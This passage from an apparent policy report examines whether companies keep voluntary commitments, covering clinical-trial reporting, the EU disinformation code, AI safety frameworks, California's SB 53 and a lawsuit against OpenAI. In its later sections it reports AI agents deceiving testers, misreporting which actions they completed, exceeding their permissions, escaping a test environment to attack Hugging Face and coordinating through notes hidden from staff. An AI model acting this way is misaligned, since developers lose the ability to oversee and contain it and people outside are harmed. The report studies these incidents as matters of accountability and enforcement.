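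DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial that public records identified as due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The share reporting on time had stopped improving in mid-2018. Trials run by the US government did worst, at 31.4%.

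DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any fines or other enforcement under the new rules. Overdue trials were easy to detect, because the researchers' website named every one and updated the list daily. The simple deterrence calculation is based on the authority acting on what it detects, but for these trials the chance of a fine was close to zero even though the chance of detection was close to 100%.

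Two-fifths of trials nevertheless met the deadline. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government organisers, and organisers with many trials did far better than those with few. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help. Submissions rose sharply as the deadline approached, so the deadline apparently mattered even without a fine. Among overdue trials, however, those run by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported. This may be because companies that missed the deadline were more likely than other late organisers to have chosen to withhold their results.

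The FDA has since used the early steps of its procedure, though rarely.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Reminders sent on 30 March 2026 | More than 2,200 recipients, about more than 3,000 trials |
| Pre-notices, 2013 to April 2026 | 232 |
| Formal notices, 2021 to July 2026 | 8 |
| Fines | 0 |

FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* gives the count of pre-notices. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table lists the eight formal notices, and its penalties column is empty. Two notices went to individual doctors, one to a foundation and five to companies, none of them among the largest drugmakers. This may partly be because large trial organisers comply more often, but it gives no evidence that the FDA would fine a powerful company.

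In October 2026 the FDA sent further letters to the biotech companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). Duchesnay had tested a drug for morning sickness in pregnant adolescents. It entered some results in the registry's system in June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent it a pre-notice in March 2026, nearly four years later.

Campaigners asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine organisers that ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests, saying it aims for voluntary compliance because legal action is slow and expensive. To impose a fine, it must gather evidence and witnesses to prove the violation, and the organiser can demand a hearing and then appeal twice. Even a pre-notice requires staff to read confidential documents about the trial, because no software can reliably identify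 which trials the law covers.

Because of this difficulty, estimates of how many trials lack results differ. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. An independent tracker put the share at 21.5%, according to the campaign group TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). Even a simple duty to post a document by a certain date is hard to enforce if outsiders cannot tell who must comply. An AI law would have the same problem if it used developers' confidential test results to decide which models it covered.

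The FDA also argued that its mild approach worked. By December 2023 it had issued five formal notices, and all five cases had been settled without a fine. It had inspected more than 430 trial organisers and investigators and found few breaches. However, its inspectors may mostly visit organisers that are seeking approval for a product and so have more reason to be careful.

The letters seem to work on those who receive them, but the FDA sent only 232 pre-notices in thirteen years, while thousands of results were missing. The March 2026 reminders took much less work because the FDA sent them by automated email without first reviewing each case. TranspariMED had recommended this approach, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped write the campaigners' petition, worried that the reminders might be "more symbolic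 than substantive".

Reporting has improved since 2019, when 36% of due trials had no results. Part of the improvement is automatic, because organisers that missed the deadline have had more years to report late. Publicity may also have helped, as may pressure from the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research. It has sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches to the institutions it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting* (2025). A university that depends on government grants may fear losing them more than being fined by the FDA, which has never imposed such a fine.

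### The EU's disinformation code

Drug companies cannot shorten the list of results the law requires them to report, but online platforms that signed the EU's code on disinformation could drop commitments, and many did so just before the code gained legal weight.

The code dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022, according to the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* website. The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, along with fact-checkers, researchers and advertising groups. The commitments include labelling political advertisements, cutting off advertising money for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data.

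For years, the only routine check was a report that each large platform wrote about itself every six months. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), an assessment by a European network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the reports for the first half of 2024 from seven services run by four companies, but it relied mainly on the actions those companies chose to report. A platform might report how many posts it had labelled without the data an outsider would need to judge how many it had missed. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from fact-checkers who worked with the platforms, accused some platforms of ignoring their commitments for years.

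In February 2025 the European Commission and national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. The Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Signing the code is still voluntary, and breaking it does not automatically breach the Act, but regulators can now use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a platform has done enough. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that the new code contains 43 commitments, that an independent auditor must check each large platform's compliance every year, and that any signatory may withdraw. The platforms hire and pay these auditors, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment.

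Before the change took effect, the platforms had to state which commitments they would accept. The Commission published their answers on 22 January 2025. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reported that several platforms had cut their commitments considerably. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found 31% fewer commitments, with major cuts in fact-checking, transparency of political advertising and support for researchers. EFCSN complained that companies that had abandoned commitments still presented themselves as active members.

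The timing suggests that the companies dropped promises that were about to become legally risky to break, but legal risk was probably not the only reason. The new US administration was attacking European rules on online content, and Meta had just announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. The companies may also never have kept some of the commitments they dropped, in which case the shorter list was more accurate and users lost little.

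X, then called Twitter, had gone further and left the code entirely in May 2023, according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The code covers both subjects, but the fine was for breaching duties in the Act itself, which X could not opt out of.

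The converted code has a shorter record, since the platforms published their first reports under it in 2026. That year, the European Commission called it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance with the Act. A platform that has dropped most of its commitments has little to fear from an audit of the rest, so the benchmark will matter mainly if regulators also ask why the platform dropped them.

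If the law requires AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, they could choose easy promises, as the participants in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment did. The fine against X suggests a remedy, which is to set a minimum duty in law and let companies add to it voluntarily.

### Breaches and promises missing from the records

The trial registry is unusual because outsiders can count the trials that should have reported as well as those that did. No comparable count exists for privacy promises. The FTC's Facebook and Safe Harbor cases include only breaches that the agency discovered and chose to pursue, so a rise in cases could mean companies were breaking more promises or the agency was looking harder. Most cases also end in a settlement, so no court tests the agency's account.

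A breach can go undetected even when a registry is complete. DeVito and colleagues checked whether results appeared on time but not whether they were accurate, so an organiser could report misleading figures by the deadline and count as compliant. Similarly, an AI company could publish a safety report on the day of release even though the test it describes was badly run.

Promises that companies weaken to avoid liability are even harder to count. Democracy Reporting International could measure the cuts to the disinformation code because all signatories worked from the same list of commitments, but privacy policies have no common list. If a company replaces "we never share your data" with "we may share your data with partners", the FTC loses a promise it could have enforced. If many companies did the same, the agency would bring fewer cases, and the decline could look like better compliance.

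## How far AI companies have kept their commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to nearly the same eight promises in the White House commitments, so they share a common list. Nobody can count how many companies break or drop the promises in their privacy policies, because those policies have no such list. Several outside groups have checked AI companies against the White House list or similar ones. They work mostly from what the companies publish, so their scores measure disclosure as well as conduct.

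### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

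The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels for AI content | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
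| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. Its summary gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for securing model weights. Its detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

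The figure for watermarks overstates compliance. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so the commitment did not apply to them, but they still received full marks. Without those marks, the average across all commitments falls from 53% to about 50%.

Companies kept their commitments best where disclosure also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations.

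A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because an action it took but did not disclose scores zero. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, since a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

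The scoring was also lenient in places. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Schemes that reward people for reporting flaws raise a similar problem. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment. The schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All three later received a point for including AI in their schemes.

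The scores also have no baseline, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023 or similar companies that never signed. The 53% therefore does not measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, even though both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better, which would be another selection effect.

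### The Seoul deadline and the elections accord

The Seoul frameworks were due at the Paris summit, and a deadline is easier to check than a general promise. On 19 February 2025, shortly after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the Seoul promise. Publishing a document was not enough to meet its standard, since Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft.

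By the simpler test, twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published a framework when METR counted them in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. That 60% is the clearest compliance figure for any AI commitment, because it does not depend on how a scorer reads a vague sentence, but it is also the least informative about safety. Google's framework of February 2025 described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta qualified a security promise with the words "commercially practicable". Both companies published on time, but with such wording it would be hard to show that either had broken its promise.

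In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed the AI Elections Accord, making eight promises about deceptive AI content in elections. The accord did not require progress reports, but signatories had three opportunities to report on their own progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates in September, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked them for information in December.

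According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66% of their promises. This is a weak test, because the Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them and many answers had little content. X, for instance, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measures.

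The higher response to Warner fits the evidence from voluntary pollution programmes, where attention from a regulator seemed to matter more than the pledge. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, so companies had more reason to answer him than to answer a nonprofit. But he also asked first, and some companies may have thought one answer was enough.

### Grades for frameworks and for companies

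Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the adequacy of the twelve published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

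The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. No company scored more than 10% for plans to look for kinds of risk that nobody had identified before. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods. G42's third-place result needs caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

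These scores do not measure compliance, but Stelling and colleagues give one example of a company that failed to follow its framework. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's abilities and tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published the following month.

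The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most recent grades, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares the three sets of results for companies that appear in at least two sets or have an overall grade of F.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
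|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | no framework | F |

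OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the first measures evidence that it kept some fairly easy promises and the second measures how much its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute's grades combine compliance and adequacy with other matters, such as safety research and military use, so a change in grade is weak evidence about promises. Between the winter 2025 edition and the next, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+.

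### Changes that companies do not announce

All these scores apply to a framework or a company at one moment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu instead compared successive versions of the frameworks to see what companies had changed and whether they had said so. The comparison covered twelve revisions by seven companies and 710 commitments, including new ones. It had four steps:

1. List every statement in the old version in which the company commits to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may".
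2. Find the matching passage in the new version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Record any new commitments as well.
3. Count a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.
4. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and decide whether someone who read only that account would learn of the change.

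Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these changes and did not mention 118. For the other 134, they named the right topic without saying what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

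Zhu calculates two rates of silent change from these numbers. The lenient rate, which counts only the 118 unmentioned changes, is 30%. The strict rate, which also counts the 134 partly announced ones, is 64%. One unmentioned change concerned outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in the company's changelog mentioned this.

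Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage measures the net effect on safety, because each change counts equally. For example, Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the removal of a promise to pause.

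Companies also seemed less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But on the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were therefore about equally likely to mention the topic of a weakening or a strengthening, but less likely to describe a weakening clearly.

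A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass at coding the changes in the study, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. Other Claude models repeated the work as a check, but no other person coded the changes independently. Using Claude is also awkward because Anthropic wrote some of the frameworks in the study.

The models' labels matched closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. In one check, agreement on announcements fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share that were silent.

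A company that weakens a commitment and never mentions it arguably breaches the Seoul condition that companies publish their reasons for a change. A silent change does not prove that the company meant to hide anything, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

The most controversial revision was largely public. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

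Version 3.0 replaced this general commitment with a modest set of measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. According to the text Zhu quotes, this promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

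Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on safety and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone.

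Competition was the other main reason. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

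In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them. Outside experts will review the risk reports only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to any of Anthropic's models when it announced the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

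The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In the terms used for the Seoul promises, however, Anthropic weakened the promise before it fell due, since it said it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

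The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. A footnote added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Zhu found that the same revision dropped the original commitment to pause if Anthropic could not meet its own safety requirements in time. Instead, the policy said Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention this change. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

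Williams and Freund still came to see the revision fairly positively, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the company's candour, but it implies that the original promise had limited credibility. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting.

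Anthropic was candid about the pause in its account of version 3.0, but it left out or only partly described many other changes. By Zhu's count, the account omitted 27 of 86 material changes and described another 31 only in part. One omitted change removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for the versions immediately before and after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself.

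Concern for its reputation did not stop Anthropic from dropping the commitment, and the visible damage was modest. The company drew hostile commentary and lost some people's trust. The Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the change, but still gave it the highest overall grade, the same C+ as before. The damage may have been modest partly because Anthropic's main rivals had retreated too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together. These companies received more attention than most companies did for missing their 2020 emissions targets, but when all the leaders are criticised, customers and staff have little reason to move from one to another.

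Concern for reputation may even have encouraged the change. Williams and Freund point out that, under the old commitment, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to the company's reputation. A company that expects to break such a promise can reduce the damage by withdrawing the promise first, much as the platforms cut their disinformation commitments before the EU's code gained legal weight.

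### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no outsider had forced it to. It had planned to release the model in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reported the cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing an article in The Wall Street Journal. The New York Times also reported that the model had not met safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

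GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system does what people intend. According to a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had completed. It also continued tasks without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools and services even when this was unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model had fallen short of the company's internal standards.

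This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that public commitments work. Jain cited an internal standard, and OpenAI's published rules on severe risks cover dangers such as biological weapons, not a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI might have made the same decision without a published framework.

Reputation could still have played a part, because the decision followed a very public failure. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after months of leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which had covered only the "highest risk workloads". Another incident involving an agent that exceeded its permissions would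 have looked much worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them more reason to worry about how investors saw them.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers who pay for an AI agent to complete a task will soon notice if it lies about having finished. The cancellation was also easier to bear because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. A pause in all development, of the kind Anthropic had promised, could have harmed a company far more by letting competitors overtake it.

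The two decisions resemble the record of Responsible Care, whose members had fewer accidents but did not reduce their pollution. An unreliable AI agent quickly harms the company that sells it, while weak safeguards against a biological attack mostly endanger other people. Reputation is therefore likely to protect the public best where a company's customers would notice the failure.

Checking whether a company has kept its commitments also depends on what the company chooses to reveal. OpenAI ran the alignment tests internally, and the public learned of the results after it had decided to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had released the model, outsiders might have discovered its faults through use, but they would have struggled to prove that OpenAI knew it had failed the tests.

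## The first legal enforcement against AI developers

Governments can get around this problem more easily than journalists or nonprofits, because they can demand a company's internal records and ask a court to punish it for withholding them. The FTC demanded internal records from OpenAI in July 2023, and more authorities used such powers on AI developers in 2026. Some of the powers come from new AI laws in California and the European Union, and others from older laws against misleading the public. By early December 2026, these powers had led to several investigations and lawsuits, but no court had found that an AI developer broke a safety commitment.

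### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

1. publish a safety framework and follow it;
2. publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons;
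3. publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk;
4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
5. report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
6. give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

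The law also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection could be as important as the reporting duties, since outsiders can rarely tell when a company has skipped a test. At Peach Bottom, too, engineers inside the control room exposed the worst misconduct. But SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so a salesperson who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

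A company that breaks these rules or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. A framework has to cover certain subjects, such as risk thresholds and security, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, as the participants in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment did. Companies must explain changes to their frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken them unnoticed. If a company publishes a revised framework but explains only half of the changes, as in several of the revisions Zhu studied, the attorney general could argue that the company has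 not given its reasons.

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for incident reports and a higher fine for repeated violations.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 72 hours |
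| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's higher fine for later violations is a simple graduated penalty, though still a fixed amount.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. In February 2026 it alleged that the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. A fine for breaking such a rule would depend on how a court interpreted OpenAI's own wording.

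A later accusation concerns a different document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, it commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
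- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards, OpenAI's public reports on its models, did not give a tier for any of the four risks.

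OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

This reply is more convincing for hacking and biological weapons than for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers the first two risks, so OpenAI had at least published assessments of them, though in a different format. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI has no assessment for loss of control. That is the most serious part of the accusation, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test only weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

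Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but that does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be over whether the framework or SB 53 required publication. If it never assigned them, it skipped a procedure it had promised to follow. The attorney general could demand the records to find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers.

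The possible fine also depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases counts once, or $12 million if each missing tier counts, which would make twelve violations. OpenAI could easily afford either amount. An official finding might hurt it more than the fine by giving customers and journalists stronger evidence than a nonprofit's accusation, much as OSHA's press releases did with workplace violations.

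### The Hugging Face attack

The escape happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its released products from performing dangerous hacking tasks, as a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) noted in a letter. Testing a model's full abilities may require turning off these filters, but the company then depends on isolation and monitoring to contain the model.

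Both failed. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Even so, California's authorities said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A serious break-in at a company that hosts AI models may meet none of these conditions.

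The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This part of the definition fits the Hugging Face attack most closely, but a company could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. These included cases in which a model acted on its own.

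A definition based on injury leaves out the incidents a regulator could learn from with the least harm. An agent that escapes from a test and does little damage exposes the same weakness in the test environment as one that escapes and shuts down a hospital. But under a broader definition, if companies had to report every time an agent exceeded its permissions, they might send more reports than a small state office could read.

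Although SB 53's reporting threshold meant that nobody had to report the attack, OpenAI could still have violated other parts of the law. If its framework promised to monitor models during tests and OpenAI did not do so, the attorney general could seek a fine for that failure.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims, only one of which depends on what OpenAI had promised.

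The first claim is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading its users and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, adds that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If that report is accurate, the suit is a direct attempt to penalise a developer for breaking its published safety framework.

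The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with a whole community. It does not require a company to have promised anything, so it would survive if the court decided that OpenAI's statements were too vague to mislead anyone, and a company could not avoid it by weakening its framework.

The complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint's introduction does not invoke SB 53 either, and news reports describe only the two claims. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute. But the first major suit over a frontier developer's safety practices relies mainly on laws much older than the technology.

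Those laws may suit the case better than SB 53, which fines specific failures, such as not following the framework the law requires. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness Framework is not that document. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any misleading business statement, including one in a blog post, and lets the court order OpenAI to change its conduct. Such an order could matter more than a fine, since a company that ignores it can be held in contempt of court.

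The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. If it counted each of a million users who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications. Besides the fines, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

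### How often OpenAI lost control of its agents

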